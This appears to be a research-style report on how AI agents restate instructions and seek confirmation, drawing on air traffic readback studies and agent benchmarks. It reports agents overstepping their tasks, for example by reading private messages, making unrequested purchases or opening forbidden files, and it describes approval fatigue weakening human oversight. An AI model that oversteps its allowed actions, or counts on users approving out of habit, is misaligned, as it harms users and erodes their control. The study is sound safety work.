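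In another example, the user asks for astronauts' average mission length. The code counts missions by looking for "STS", the prefix of Space Shuttle flights, so it finds none for some astronauts and leaves their cells empty. The user can see from the empty cells that something is wrong and can find the cause in the translated steps.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the steps worked as instructions by feeding them back to Codex and comparing the new code's output with the original's. Across 126 test requests and 191 from participants, the outputs matched about 85 percent of the time. So if a tool regenerates its code from steps the user has approved, the result may differ from the one the steps described. An agent should run the same code it translated into steps, and translate again after any edit.

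Even a rule-based translation involves choices that can mislead. Python counts positions from zero, so "position 1" in the code is the second item in a list. The tool therefore adds one to each position before displaying it and subtracts one before sending the text back to the model. The tool also covers only part of Python and of Pandas, the data library that the code uses. A language model could translate the rest, preferably without seeing the original instruction, because it might otherwise describe what the user asked for instead of what the code does.

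The user study was small and does not show that translation gets people to the right answer sooner. Half of the 24 participants used the translated steps, and the other half used a version that encouraged them to break the task down themselves and specify the kind of result they expected. Everyone completed all three tasks. On the third, the group with translated steps needed an average of 4.5 requests and the other group 2.4, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues report only qualitative advantages. They conclude from participants' comments during and after the tasks that the translated steps helped people better understand what the system could do and how to ask for it.

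The spreadsheet tool can run code before it shows the steps because it only adds results and cannot overwrite the original data. An archiving agent would have to show the translation first and explain its terms. "Financial_year is 2025" may describe the query exactly, but the user may not know whether the firm names a financial year after the year in which it starts or the one in which it ends. Including dates in the preview would make this clear.

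### A back-brief for military planning

Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem with a tool that gives a back-brief in the military sense. In *How a machine can understand the command intent*, they expect future AI systems to help officers by testing many courses of action in a simulated battle. How good a course of action is depends on what the commander wants to achieve. Someone now has to program that intent by hand, which takes up valuable time, so Schadd and colleagues tested whether a tool could work from an intent written in the commander's own words.

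The tool analyses the language and grammar of the text to find the relevant information, then shows the commander a visual representation of the intent as the back-brief. The work also produced a computable measure of effectiveness based on the intent, so software can score how well a course of action serves it.

The researchers proposed a new numerical measure of how well the tool understands an intent. They also tested the results qualitatively with platoon commanders of the 11th Airmobile Brigade, who were pleasantly surprised by how well the tool understood and appreciated the feedback that let them check its understanding.

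That response suggests officers would find such a back-brief useful. It does not show how often the tool misreads an intent, and it concerns understanding, not execution. To test execution, researchers would have to compare the courses of action the measure ranks highest with those the commanders would choose, then see how they turn out. Schadd and colleagues describe the measure as a first step towards connecting command intent with machine learning for planning.

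In this design, the commander checks a picture, but the planning software would act on the measure. Suppose the commander writes, "Take the bridge by dawn and keep losses low." The picture could show the right bridge and time while the measure gave speed ten times as much weight as losses. The commander would approve the picture, and the software would favour fast plans with heavy losses. To expose the weighting, the tool could score two sample plans, a quick one with heavy losses and a slower one with few, and let the commander confirm or reject the ranking.

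Human officers can miss such differences too. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), on the command of soldiers working with machines, goes too far in claiming that subordinates show they understood their orders correctly when they restate the mission and the intent. Holder describes a field experiment by Shattuck in which battalion commanders wrote orders with a statement of intent, and company commanders used these to write their own orders. Shattuck then presented the company commanders with a change, such as an obstacle that made their mission impossible or an early success that left them free to do something else.

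The battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases, and six of those were not very good matches. How long two officers had worked together made no significant difference. Some officers disagreed about the meaning of key terms such as "delay". The experiment tested written orders, not restatements. But two officers who understand "delay" differently could both use the word in a restatement and believe they agreed.

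Holder wants people to be able to confirm a robot's understanding of the goal and priorities at the start, and to follow its progress or divergence afterwards. The training methods in his review combine back-briefs with focused questions, such as when a unit will move its troops, and with "what-ifs". An agent could use what-ifs by stating what it will do in cases the instruction does not mention. A user would learn more about how the agent understands "closed" from "If a closed account still has an unpaid invoice, I will archive it anyway" than from another paraphrase.

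### Explicit and implicit confirmation

The user also needs a convenient way to respond to a restatement. Spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone timetable services, can check their understanding in two ways. In explicit confirmation, the system asks a separate question to check what it understood, such as "So you want to travel to Amsterdam?" In implicit confirmation, it includes its understanding in the next question, such as "When do you want to travel to Amsterdam?" A caller who answers without objecting has accepted Amsterdam as the destination.

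In *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (2001), Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues studied 120 telephone dialogues in which 20 people asked two Dutch systems about trains. The systems misheard callers and made assumptions, including that everyone wanted to travel that day. One caller asked to go from Eindhoven to Reuver, and the system replied, "On what day do you want to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum?" The caller had to reject the wrong station and deal with the question about the day.

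The table shows how callers replied, depending on whether the system's question contained an error.

| | Explicit, no error | Explicit, error | Implicit, no error | Implicit, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of reply, in words | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Reply includes "yes" or similar | 93 percent | 6 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Reply includes "no" or similar | 0 percent | 57 percent | 0 percent | 15 percent |
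| Caller corrects a detail | 0 percent | 73 percent | 0 percent | 92 percent |
| Caller is silent | 0 percent | 3 percent | 3 percent | 10 percent |

Callers needed more effort to correct errors in implicit confirmations, and their corrections were harder for software to recognise because they rarely began with a plain "no". Only 29 of the implicit questions contained an error, so the percentages in that column are rough. The table also leaves out 44 exchanges, including those in which a caller accepted a wrong result, so it cannot show how often people notice errors.

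After an explicit question, the absence of a "yes" was the best single sign of an error, identifying 94 percent of errors. An agent should likewise wait for a clear confirmation before a risky action, rather than treat every reply that isn't an objection as consent.

Krahmer and colleagues recommend starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit confirmation when there are signs of trouble. Users seem to want something similar. In *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling*, Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg (2004) found that when a dialogue contained no errors, people preferred a final confirmation, which took fewer turns to check, and when an error occurred, they preferred explicit confirmation. *Requesting confirmation*, a guide from the speech software maker Nuance, advises developers to confirm related items together, because needless confirmation can double the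 length of an interaction.

Today's language models can interpret a long, indirect correction much better than the systems of 2001 could, but the user still has to notice the error inside a question about something else. An archiving agent might write, "I'm copying the accounts that closed between April 2025 and March 2026. Which folder should I use?" If the dates are wrong and the user answers only "the usual one", the error goes uncorrected. That is tolerable while the agent is only making copies. Before it deletes the originals, it should explicitly ask the user to confirm the dates, the test for "closed" and the deletion in one message.

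### Plan approval in current products

Several coding agents offer this kind of explicit, final confirmation as a plan mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude first reads files and runs commands to explore the project, then writes a plan. Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made available a mode that bypasses permission checks. The user can also ask Claude for changes or edit the plan directly in a text editor.

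The data company Snowflake describes a similar arrangement for its coding agent in *Agent mode and Plan mode*. In plan mode, the agent can search the code and documentation and ask clarifying questions, but it cannot modify files. In its default mode, it starts work immediately. xAI recommends planning for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and advises users to skip it for renames and obvious bug fixes. xAI's agent can also enter plan mode on its own when a task looks ambiguous, but this safeguard fails when the agent overlooks the ambiguity.

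Because the agent explores before it writes, its plan can draw on what it found as well as on the instruction. For example, an archiving agent that has looked at the database could name the column it will use for the year. But the agent writes the plan before the edits, so the plan cannot be a restatement of them, and the agent may later depart from it. Anthropic suggests that development teams track how often the merged changes still match the saved plan.

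An optional setting in Claude Code lets the user approve the plan and clear the context that built up during planning. The agent then has to rely much more on the approved text, which brings the plan closer to what the agent acts on but also makes omissions more serious. If the user explained during planning that "last year" meant 2025 and the plan still reads "last year", the explanation may be lost.

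Approval steps can also put users off. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), a developer who normally gave the agent full permissions recalls that early versions of plan mode did not keep them. The agent asked for approval so often that the developer never really used plan mode.

Users who tire of repeated approvals can choose automated review, called auto mode, when they approve a plan. Anthropic notes that auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. The plan may therefore be the last restatement the user sees before the agent finishes, so it needs to state anything the agent could otherwise guess, including the dates, the test for "closed" and what happens to the originals.

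## Whether people notice a wrong restatement

A restatement that shows the wrong dates helps only if the user compares it with what they want, sees the difference and objects. The earlier calculation assumed that the user notices every error the restatement shows. If the user notices only a share n of them, a task goes wrong with probability p × (1 − s × n), where p is again the chance of a wrong interpretation and s is the share of wrong interpretations that the restatement shows. With p at 20 percent and s at 70 percent, as before, 6 percent of tasks go wrong if the user notices every visible error, 13 percent if they notice half, and 18.6 percent if they notice one in ten. The last figure is close to the 20 percent that would go wrong with no restatement.

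### What air traffic controllers catch

Air traffic controllers check pilots' readbacks of clearances, and researchers can use tapes of the radio traffic to count the errors controllers miss. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) examined 47 hours of tape from eight US centres that control aircraft between airports. Pilots made 27 errors in reading back 3,576 clearances, and controllers missed three of those errors, or 11 percent. Clearances with five or more pieces of information made up 4 percent of the total but accounted for 26 percent of the readback errors.

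Controllers closer to the airport missed more readback errors. Cardosi, Brett and Han (1996), in *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, studied 48 hours of tape from eight facilities that guide arriving and departing aircraft. About 1 percent of readbacks contained an error, and controllers failed to notice or correct 40 percent of those errors.

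*Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) compares these results with studies of control towers. Controllers corrected 89 percent of readback errors en route, 60 percent on approach and departure, 63 percent on tower frequencies and 50 percent on ground frequencies, for an average of 66 percent. Workload may explain the differences, but the tapes don't show what else the controllers were doing. All of these rates describe American radio traffic in the early to mid-1990s, and the en route figure is based on only 27 errors.

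The figures for air traffic controllers can't serve as estimates of n for someone using an AI agent. A controller is trained, knows which altitude or heading to listen for, and hears the readback seconds after giving the clearance. The user of an agent may never have decided exactly what "closed" means. But the user can reread a written restatement, while the controller hears the readback once and is often already planning the next transmission.

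Users probably miss errors in a restatement for the same reason controllers miss them in a readback. More than 99 percent of readbacks are correct, so controllers expect to hear a correct one, and people tend to hear what they expect. Someone who catches one mistake can also miss another. In one incident, a controller cleared an aircraft to climb to 10,000 feet and to turn on leaving 3,000. The pilot read back "13" for the climb and "2" for the turn. The controllers corrected the altitude for the turn but missed the error in the climb. A user who has just corrected the year in a restatement may likewise stop reading before the line about deleting the originals.

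### Errors in the incident reports

To find out why such errors happen, Cardosi and colleagues studied 386 reports that pilots and controllers filed with the US Aviation Safety Reporting System between July 1991 and May 1996. They found 407 communication errors, most of which fell into three types.

| Type | Share of errors | What happened | The same error with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readback/hearback error | 47 percent | The pilot repeated the clearance wrongly and the controller did not correct it | The restatement shows a misreading and the user confirms it |
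| No readback | 25 percent | The pilot acknowledged the clearance without repeating it | The agent replies "Got it" and starts work |
| Hearback error type II | 18 percent | The pilot correctly repeated a clearance that the controller had not meant to give | The agent faithfully restates an instruction that was itself wrong |

These shares do not show how often each type occurs in normal operations. Controllers correct most errors immediately, and people usually file a report only when an error had consequences. The reports are also voluntary, and most give one person's account.

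A readback can also be too ambiguous to check. In one case, a controller told a pilot to turn left to heading 270. The pilot answered, "OK, leaving 310 for 270." The controller took this to mean a turn from a heading of 310 degrees to one of 270. The pilot meant altitudes, and descended from 31,000 feet towards 27,000, coming too close to another aircraft. Both people had heard the number correctly. Cardosi and colleagues therefore want pilots to say whether a number is an altitude or a heading when they read it back.

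Suppose an archiving agent promises to archive "the accounts that closed last year". A user who means the calendar year will read it that way and feel reassured, even if the agent means something else. People can be lenient in judging whether a decision matches their intent, even when the decision is concrete. The battalion commanders in Shattuck's experiment accepted some decisions that fitted their intent poorly.

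### When the instruction itself is wrong

Type II errors are harder to prevent because the restatement accurately repeats the controller's own mistake. One controller meant to assign a heading of 050 degrees but said 200. The pilot read back 200, and the controller did not notice. Another ordered a right turn instead of a left one and also missed the error in the readback. The reports contain 73 errors of this type, and about a third led to aircraft flying closer together than the rules allow.

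Suppose a user types "archive the 2025 accounts" but means 2024. Every faithful restatement will say 2025, even if it gives exact dates, so it will match what the user typed. To catch the error, the user has to compare the restatement with what they wanted, and they may miss the difference again, as they did when typing.

Cardosi and colleagues advise controllers to compare each readback with the flight strip, a written record kept for each aircraft. A user could similarly compare the restatement with the accountant's email that prompted the request. This works only if the second record does not contain the same mistake. One controller gave an aircraft an altitude meant for another flight, then entered the wrong altitude in the aircraft's data block.

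A preview gives the user another chance to notice a mistake, since it contains facts from the database that the user did not type. Someone who meant 2024 may see the name of a client who left only last month and realise that the year is wrong. The preview would be less useful if the user were an assistant who had never met the clients.

### Plans that look right

With an AI agent, the user often has to check a plan with many steps instead of a short phrase. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge such plans. The results cover 248 online participants, who each worked through six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency or booking flights, with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The plans for three of the tasks had flaws, and the other three plans were correct.

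The researchers divided the participants into four groups according to whether they could edit the plan before it ran and whether they could check and change each action as it ran. For every task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

Two groups could not edit the plans, so everyone in them judged the same ones. Depending on the task and the group, between 79 and 97 percent trusted the flawed plans, and between 81 and 97 percent trusted the correct ones. Trust was therefore a very poor indicator of whether a plan was good. He and colleagues suggest that the plans seemed trustworthy because they were clearly and logically structured and covered most of what the task required.

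Some of that trust was more reasonable than it sounds. He and colleagues counted any plan below the top score as one people should distrust, but even with a flawed plan, the assistant working alone completed the credit card task correctly 78 percent of the time.

The currency task is a cleaner test. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The software could turn each step into only one action, so the assistant always left out a transaction unless someone changed the plan. Still, 80 to 89 percent of the participants who could not edit the plan trusted it. Understanding currency exchange would not have revealed the flaw, because the plan included both transactions. Participants needed to know how the software handled steps, which the tutorial had explained.

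Letting people edit the plan helped only a little. In the two groups that could edit, 10 and 13 percent got a correct result on the currency task. Of the 121 people in these groups, 104 changed at least one plan. But one participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", and then admitted that a couple had clearly needed another look.

Editing also introduced errors into correct plans. On a simple task about setting alarms, 89 to 95 percent of participants got a correct result when they could not edit the plan, compared with 75 to 82 percent when they could. Users can accept a wrong restatement, but they can also object to a correct one, and an agent that always defers to them will then act on their mistake.

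People did somewhat better when they saw concrete actions. In the travel task, the plan was correct, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. When the actions ran automatically, 3 to 6 percent of participants got a correct result. When participants could check each action, still only 22 to 23 percent did.

Participants had little at stake, because the money was simulated and the bonus for each good plan or correct result was five pence. The flawed plans were all for the tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of plan quality from the effect of the task. A current model would probably write better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo, but nothing in the study suggests that people would spot the remaining mistakes more easily.

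### Approving actions that nobody requested

A permission prompt gives the user less to read than a plan does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied whether people stop an agent that goes beyond its task. In August 2026, 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven overreached, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

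Yan compared three designs. One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient, amount or data involved.

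| | User decides every action | Model screens actions first | User sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6 percent | 53.9 percent | 39.6 percent |
| Prompts for overreaching actions that users approved | 40.3 percent | 46.1 percent | 66.8 percent |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

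After adjustment, people who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model screening, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead in all three groups.

The rules gave weak protection mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put the decision off until the agent was about to act. They then usually approved the action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 later let the agent read private messages.

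It isn't clear why this group approved more. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the remaining prompts went to people who were more open to such actions. Yan also added participants to this group after the main recruitment, but the result was similar without them.

Some participants may have noticed a mismatch and approved the action anyway. In the group that decided everything, 88 percent approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might welcome, but only 21 to 35 percent approved each of the other six overreaching actions. People may also have been more relaxed than they would be at home, because their own money and messages weren't at risk. Still, participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a user is catching errors.

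### How approval becomes a habit

Reading every permission prompt carefully can take more time than it is worth. Suppose that checking a prompt takes 20 seconds, one prompt in 500 is harmful, and a careful reader catches half of the harmful ones (all three figures are invented). The user then has to spend more than five and a half hours reading 1,000 prompts to stop one harmful action. Nearly every approval turns out fine, so the user learns that reading makes no difference. By contrast, if a restatement takes two minutes to check and one in five is wrong, a user who catches half of the errors finds one for every 20 minutes of reading.

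Usage figures from Anthropic fit this account. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, the company's figure was 97 percent. Anthropic also reported that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

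High approval rates alone don't prove inattention. But Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with approval becoming a habit, but testers may also have been more tired or working faster by then.

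But habit formed during the session can't fully explain the result, because about 83 percent of testers approved the command even near the start. They may have brought the habit from their ordinary work, or cared less because the code was not theirs. The vendor also ran the experiment itself and tested commands rather than restatements, so the 13.6 percent figure is not a sound general estimate of how often people notice errors.

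### Fewer and more concrete prompts

People might pay attention if software asked less often, asked at the right moments and showed something specific. The decline from 17 to 5 percent supports asking less often. Users of Claude Code also reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which suggests that they engage with less frequent, more important questions. But a rejection rate measures how often users wanted something changed, not how many bad plans they accepted. In He and colleagues' study, participants trusted most of the bad plans they saw.

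Yan's results offer a more direct comparison. Model screening cut the number of prompts from 18 to ten, seven of which were worth refusing, but people still blocked slightly less overreach than those who had to decide on all 18 actions. Removing harmless prompts did not make people better at judging the rest. A day of 18 actions may be too short for much fatigue to build up, though, so fewer prompts might help more over weeks of use.

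Making prompts concrete is better supported, although it isn't sufficient either. Participants in the travel task caught more errors when they could inspect the assistant's actions, and the controller in the "270" case would have been much more likely to notice the error if the pilot had mentioned flight levels. But Yan's prompts gave amounts and recipients, and people still approved at least 40 percent of the overreaching actions described in them.

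He and colleagues propose showing the predicted action beside each step of a plan. In the currency task, the user would have seen two transactions in the text but only one in the list of actions. Users could notice this mismatch without knowing how the software converts steps into actions, so the design could help them find flaws they would otherwise lack the expertise to spot.

An agent can also draw attention to whatever the user is least likely to expect. Cardosi and colleagues advise that if a controller tells a pilot to expect runway 23 left and then clears the aircraft for 23 right, the controller should repeat the part that changed. If the archiving agent has only made copies before, it could begin its restatement with "Unlike last time, I will delete the originals."

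When a point is in real doubt, offering the user a choice may work better than asking for approval. A user can approve "Period: April 2025 to March 2026" out of habit. If the agent instead asks whether "last year" means January to December 2025 or April 2025 to March 2026, the user can't just answer "yes" and has to look at the dates. This helps only when the agent knows that two readings exist. Choosing also takes more effort than clicking to approve, so if an agent turned every detail into a choice, users would soon learn to pick the first option.

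## How much clarification improves results

Agents handle incomplete instructions much better when they can ask questions and get answers, though they usually still do worse than with complete instructions. How much they improve depends on what is missing. Clarification often lets an agent complete a task whose goal was unclear, but it rarely helps when the user forgot to mention a limit, because the agent seldom asks about one.

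### Removing information and giving it back

To measure what an answer is worth, researchers need to know what the user really wanted. They usually start with a complete task that a program can score, remove some of the information, and compare three conditions:

- The agent has the complete instruction.
- The agent has the shortened instruction and cannot get the missing information.
- The agent has the shortened instruction and can ask for the rest. A second language model usually plays the user.

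Missing information lowers an agent's score, and asking for it recovers some share of the loss. If an agent scores 80 percent with the complete instruction, 20 percent without the information and 50 percent when it can ask, asking has recovered 30 of the 60 points lost, or half.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to coding agents. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a vague summary of each of 500 reports of software problems. The agent had to fix the problem, and the project's own tests checked the fix. When the agent could ask questions, GPT-4o played the person who had reported the problem and answered from the full report.

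Answers raised the scores of all six models in the experiment, by up to 74 percent over the condition without answers. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its score on complete reports, and Llama 3.1 70B, the weakest model, reached 54 percent. These percentages include what a model could score by guessing, so they differ from the share of the loss that answers recovered. For example, an agent that reached 60 percent of its full score by guessing and 89 percent by asking would have recovered a little under three-quarters of the loss.

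The experiment made the agents ask by telling them in the prompt that the user was holding back useful details. Without such a prompt, the models almost never asked. In a separate test, the agent received either a complete or a shortened report and could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 did not ask for clarification on 44 percent of the shortened reports. A more insistent prompt reduced this to 18 percent, but Qwen 3 Coder never asked with any prompt. The main results therefore show how much answers help once an agent asks, and an agent that decides for itself whether to ask would gain less.

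### When the agent has to notice the gap

In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) left that decision to the agent. They built 516 tasks in simulated versions of nine everyday apps, such as Amazon and Spotify. They prompted the agent to ask for help instead of making assumptions, but didn't tell it whether anything was missing.

Some tasks were underspecified, such as a request to attach a workout note when the user had two such notes. Others were impossible as stated, such as forwarding an email to an address that did not exist. In a third group, the agent needed the user's approval before going ahead. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

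| Kind of task | Necessary questions asked | Success without answers | Success when it can ask | Success with answers given in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | 51 percent | 24.5 percent | 38.2 percent | 83.3 percent |
| Impossible as stated | 80 percent | 8.8 percent | 61.8 percent | 80.4 percent |
| Needs approval | 75 percent | 22.6 percent | 58.8 percent | 76.5 percent |
| Two or three of these combined | 57 percent | 4.3 percent | 25.7 percent | 75.2 percent |
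| All tasks | 64 percent | 12.8 percent | 41.8 percent | 78.1 percent |

The agent asked far more of the necessary questions when a task was impossible than when it was underspecified. This is probably because an impossible task produces a visible failure, such as an error message about the email address. When a task is underspecified because there are two workout notes, the agent can attach either one without getting an error.

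The scores for an agent that can ask are slightly strict because a run counts as a success only if the agent asked every necessary question. An agent that guesses the right note without asking fails in that column but passes in the one before it.

In several of the approval examples that Chen and colleagues give, the instruction itself tells the agent when to check with the user. One user, whose brother often forgets items on his shopping list, asks the agent to check with him if the brother's payment doesn't match the total price. Tasks like this test whether an agent follows an approval rule it already has, not whether it would recognise on its own that an action needs approval.

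Getting an answer doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it properly. Some agents followed the user's reply but forgot an earlier requirement. Others asked several questions at once and then matched the answers to the wrong questions.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the same decision on longer tasks. They used a language model to delete information from existing tasks, then ran agents on the incomplete versions to see whether each deletion mattered. This gave them 285 tasks. Agents could ask questions through a tool named ask_user, and a simulated user answered only those about the deleted information.

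Depending on the model, the tool raised the success rate by 21 to 32 percentage points on a test of tool use and by 4 to 7 points on simulated office work. On coding tasks, the change ranged from a 1-point loss to a 22-point gain. These figures count a task as successful if any of three attempts succeeded, so the success rate for a single run should be lower.

Much of the variation in gains on the coding tasks seems to come from how often the models asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of its attempts and gained 22 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent and gained nothing. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, yet its average score for partial progress rose by 7 points when the tool was available. Scores can evidently change that much without any clarification, so the small gains on office work are weak evidence that clarification helped.

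An agent can also ask fewer questions and still get part of the benefit. When the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When the prompt described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124 questions, and partial progress rose by 16.7 points, about two-thirds as much.

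### Missing goals and missing constraints

An agent can finish a job and still break a limit the user cares about. Huang and colleagues designed AM-Bench to measure task completion and broken limits separately. They adapted 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs, and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing.

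They ran every version with five models in four harnesses. The models were two from DeepSeek, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3. Each combination attempted each version three times, which makes 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs. A program scored every run on three measures:

- Completion means that the agent produced the required output or final state and carried out the required steps.
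- Compliance means that it broke none of the constraints in the complete task, including any that its own version did not mention.
- Success means that it achieved both in the same run.

| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs in which the agent asked | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 percent | 98.7 percent | 76.5 percent | – | – |
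| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 percent | 94.3 percent | 25.0 percent | 13.2 percent | 31.6 percent |
| Goal missing | 13.8 percent | 92.5 percent | 12.5 percent | 31.8 percent | 36.6 percent |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 percent | 91.7 percent | 27.8 percent | 11.7 percent | 34.4 percent |
| Context missing | 21.0 percent | 91.9 percent | 19.4 percent | 15.6 percent | 29.1 percent |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 percent | 46.6 percent | 33.7 percent | 5.8 percent | 36.8 percent |
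| Constraints missing | 77.5 percent | 4.7 percent | 0.0 percent | 4.9 percent | 3.2 percent |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 points, while unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points but reduced compliance by 73.0 points. When constraints were missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than with the complete instruction, but every completed run broke at least one intended constraint.

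Two of the tasks show why. In one, the complete instruction is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with a missing goal includes the file's location but not what to do with it, so the agent can't finish without guessing or asking. In the other, the complete instruction is to find three times for a meeting without opening certain protected profiles and validation files. When that restriction is missing, the agent can still find three good times, but it has no indication that opening the files is a problem.

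In the meeting example, the version with missing constraints also tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and the tool descriptions no longer warn that the material is private. An agent that opens the files is doing what the instruction suggests. The instructions for constructing the tasks allowed this kind of prompt, so the 4.7 percent compliance rate partly reflects encouragement to violate the constraints, not just their omission.

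The agents never saw the rules they broke, so their low compliance was not disobedience. Their compliance rate also can't be used to estimate compliance in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately supplied tools that gave access to forbidden material. Still, a user who checks only whether the job is finished would notice most of the failures caused by a missing goal and almost none of those caused by a missing constraint.

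### Estimating the value of an answer

Nobody replied to the agents' questions in AM-Bench. Huang and colleagues instead estimated what replies would have achieved. Whenever an agent asked for information or permission, they replaced the result of that run with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Each run scores 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the agent asked for clarification, the success rate of the same model and harness over three runs of the complete task replaces that score. If the agent didn't ask, the score stays the same. For example, if the agent asked and failed, but the same system succeeds on the complete task in two runs out of three, the score changes from 0 to 0.67. The estimated gain from clarification is the average change over all runs.

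With missing goals, agents asked in 31.8 percent of runs. The replacement turned failure into success in 76.4 percent of those runs on average, and success into failure in 0.9 percent, for a gain of 0.318 × (0.764 − 0.009), or about 24 percentage points. With missing constraints, the replacement turned failure into success in 64.8 percent of the runs in which agents asked, but they asked in only 4.9 percent of runs, so the gain was about 3 points. If agents had asked about missing constraints as often as they did about missing goals, and the answers had helped as much, the gain would have been about 21 points.

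Clarification therefore mostly helps agents complete work they would otherwise leave unfinished, and it doesn't prevent most constraint violations. When constraints are missing, it would raise compliance only from 4.7 to 9.4 percent, because an agent can't ask about an omission it doesn't notice.

That explanation is less convincing for ambiguous constraints. In the ambiguous version of the meeting task, the instruction still forbids the agent to retrieve clearly secret material and tells it to decide whether it needs a profile, so the agent has something to ask about. Yet agents asked in only 5.8 percent of runs with ambiguous constraints, and in 38.6 percent of runs they finished the task but broke a limit.

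The harness affects how often agents ask. Across the six incomplete versions, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 percent of runs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. DeepSeek's V4 Pro had an estimated gain of 27.2 points in NullClaw and 0.4 points in another harness, OpenClaw. Developers may therefore be able to get agents to ask more often without changing the model. But even in NullClaw, agents asked in only about one in eight runs with missing constraints.

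The estimate is generous because it assumes that any question brings out all the missing information, even if the agent asked about something else. It also ignores limits that the agent broke before it asked. Finally, it assumes that an agent performs as well with an answer as it would have with the complete instruction from the start. GPT-5.5's results on the app tasks suggest that it does slightly worse. It succeeded on 78.1 percent of tasks when the answers were in a separate list, compared with 85.3 percent on the original tasks, though some of the modified tasks also required extra steps.

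A restatement or plan might catch some of the violations that questions miss, but AM-Bench did not test this. When users have little time, Huang and colleagues advise them to state the limits first, then the result they want, then the information the agent needs.

### When a missing constraint is easy to notice

The results from Pu and colleagues seem to contradict this. On the tool-use tasks, letting the agent ask questions raised success by 29 to 45 points when a constraint was missing and by 23 to 33 points when part of the goal was missing.

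The two groups of researchers use the word "constraint" differently. For Pu and colleagues, it is usually a detail the agent needs to do the job, such as a budget, a deadline or a threshold. An agent told to "list top customers" can detect that the request doesn't specify whether to rank them by revenue or number of orders. Most constraints in AM-Bench limit what the agent may open or change, and the agent can do the job without this information.

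Pu and colleagues also filtered out cases in which the shortened instruction had become a different but valid task. For example, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a clear request for all users. An agent has no reason to question that request, but the result will be wrong. The filter makes sense for studying whether agents notice visible gaps, but it removes many of the gaps that an agent can't detect from the instruction.

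### Comparing the gains

The table shows how much of the loss each kind of clarification recovered. The AM-Bench scores with answers are estimates.

| Tasks | Complete information | No answers | Agent can ask | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 percent | 47.0 percent | 78.0 percent | 58 percent |
| Everyday apps, GPT-5.5 | 78.1 percent | 12.8 percent | 41.8 percent | 44 percent |
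| AM-Bench, missing goals | 76.5 percent | 12.5 percent | 36.6 percent | 38 percent |
| AM-Bench, missing context | 76.5 percent | 19.4 percent | 29.1 percent | 17 percent |
| AM-Bench, missing constraints | 76.5 percent | 0.0 percent | 3.2 percent | 4 percent |

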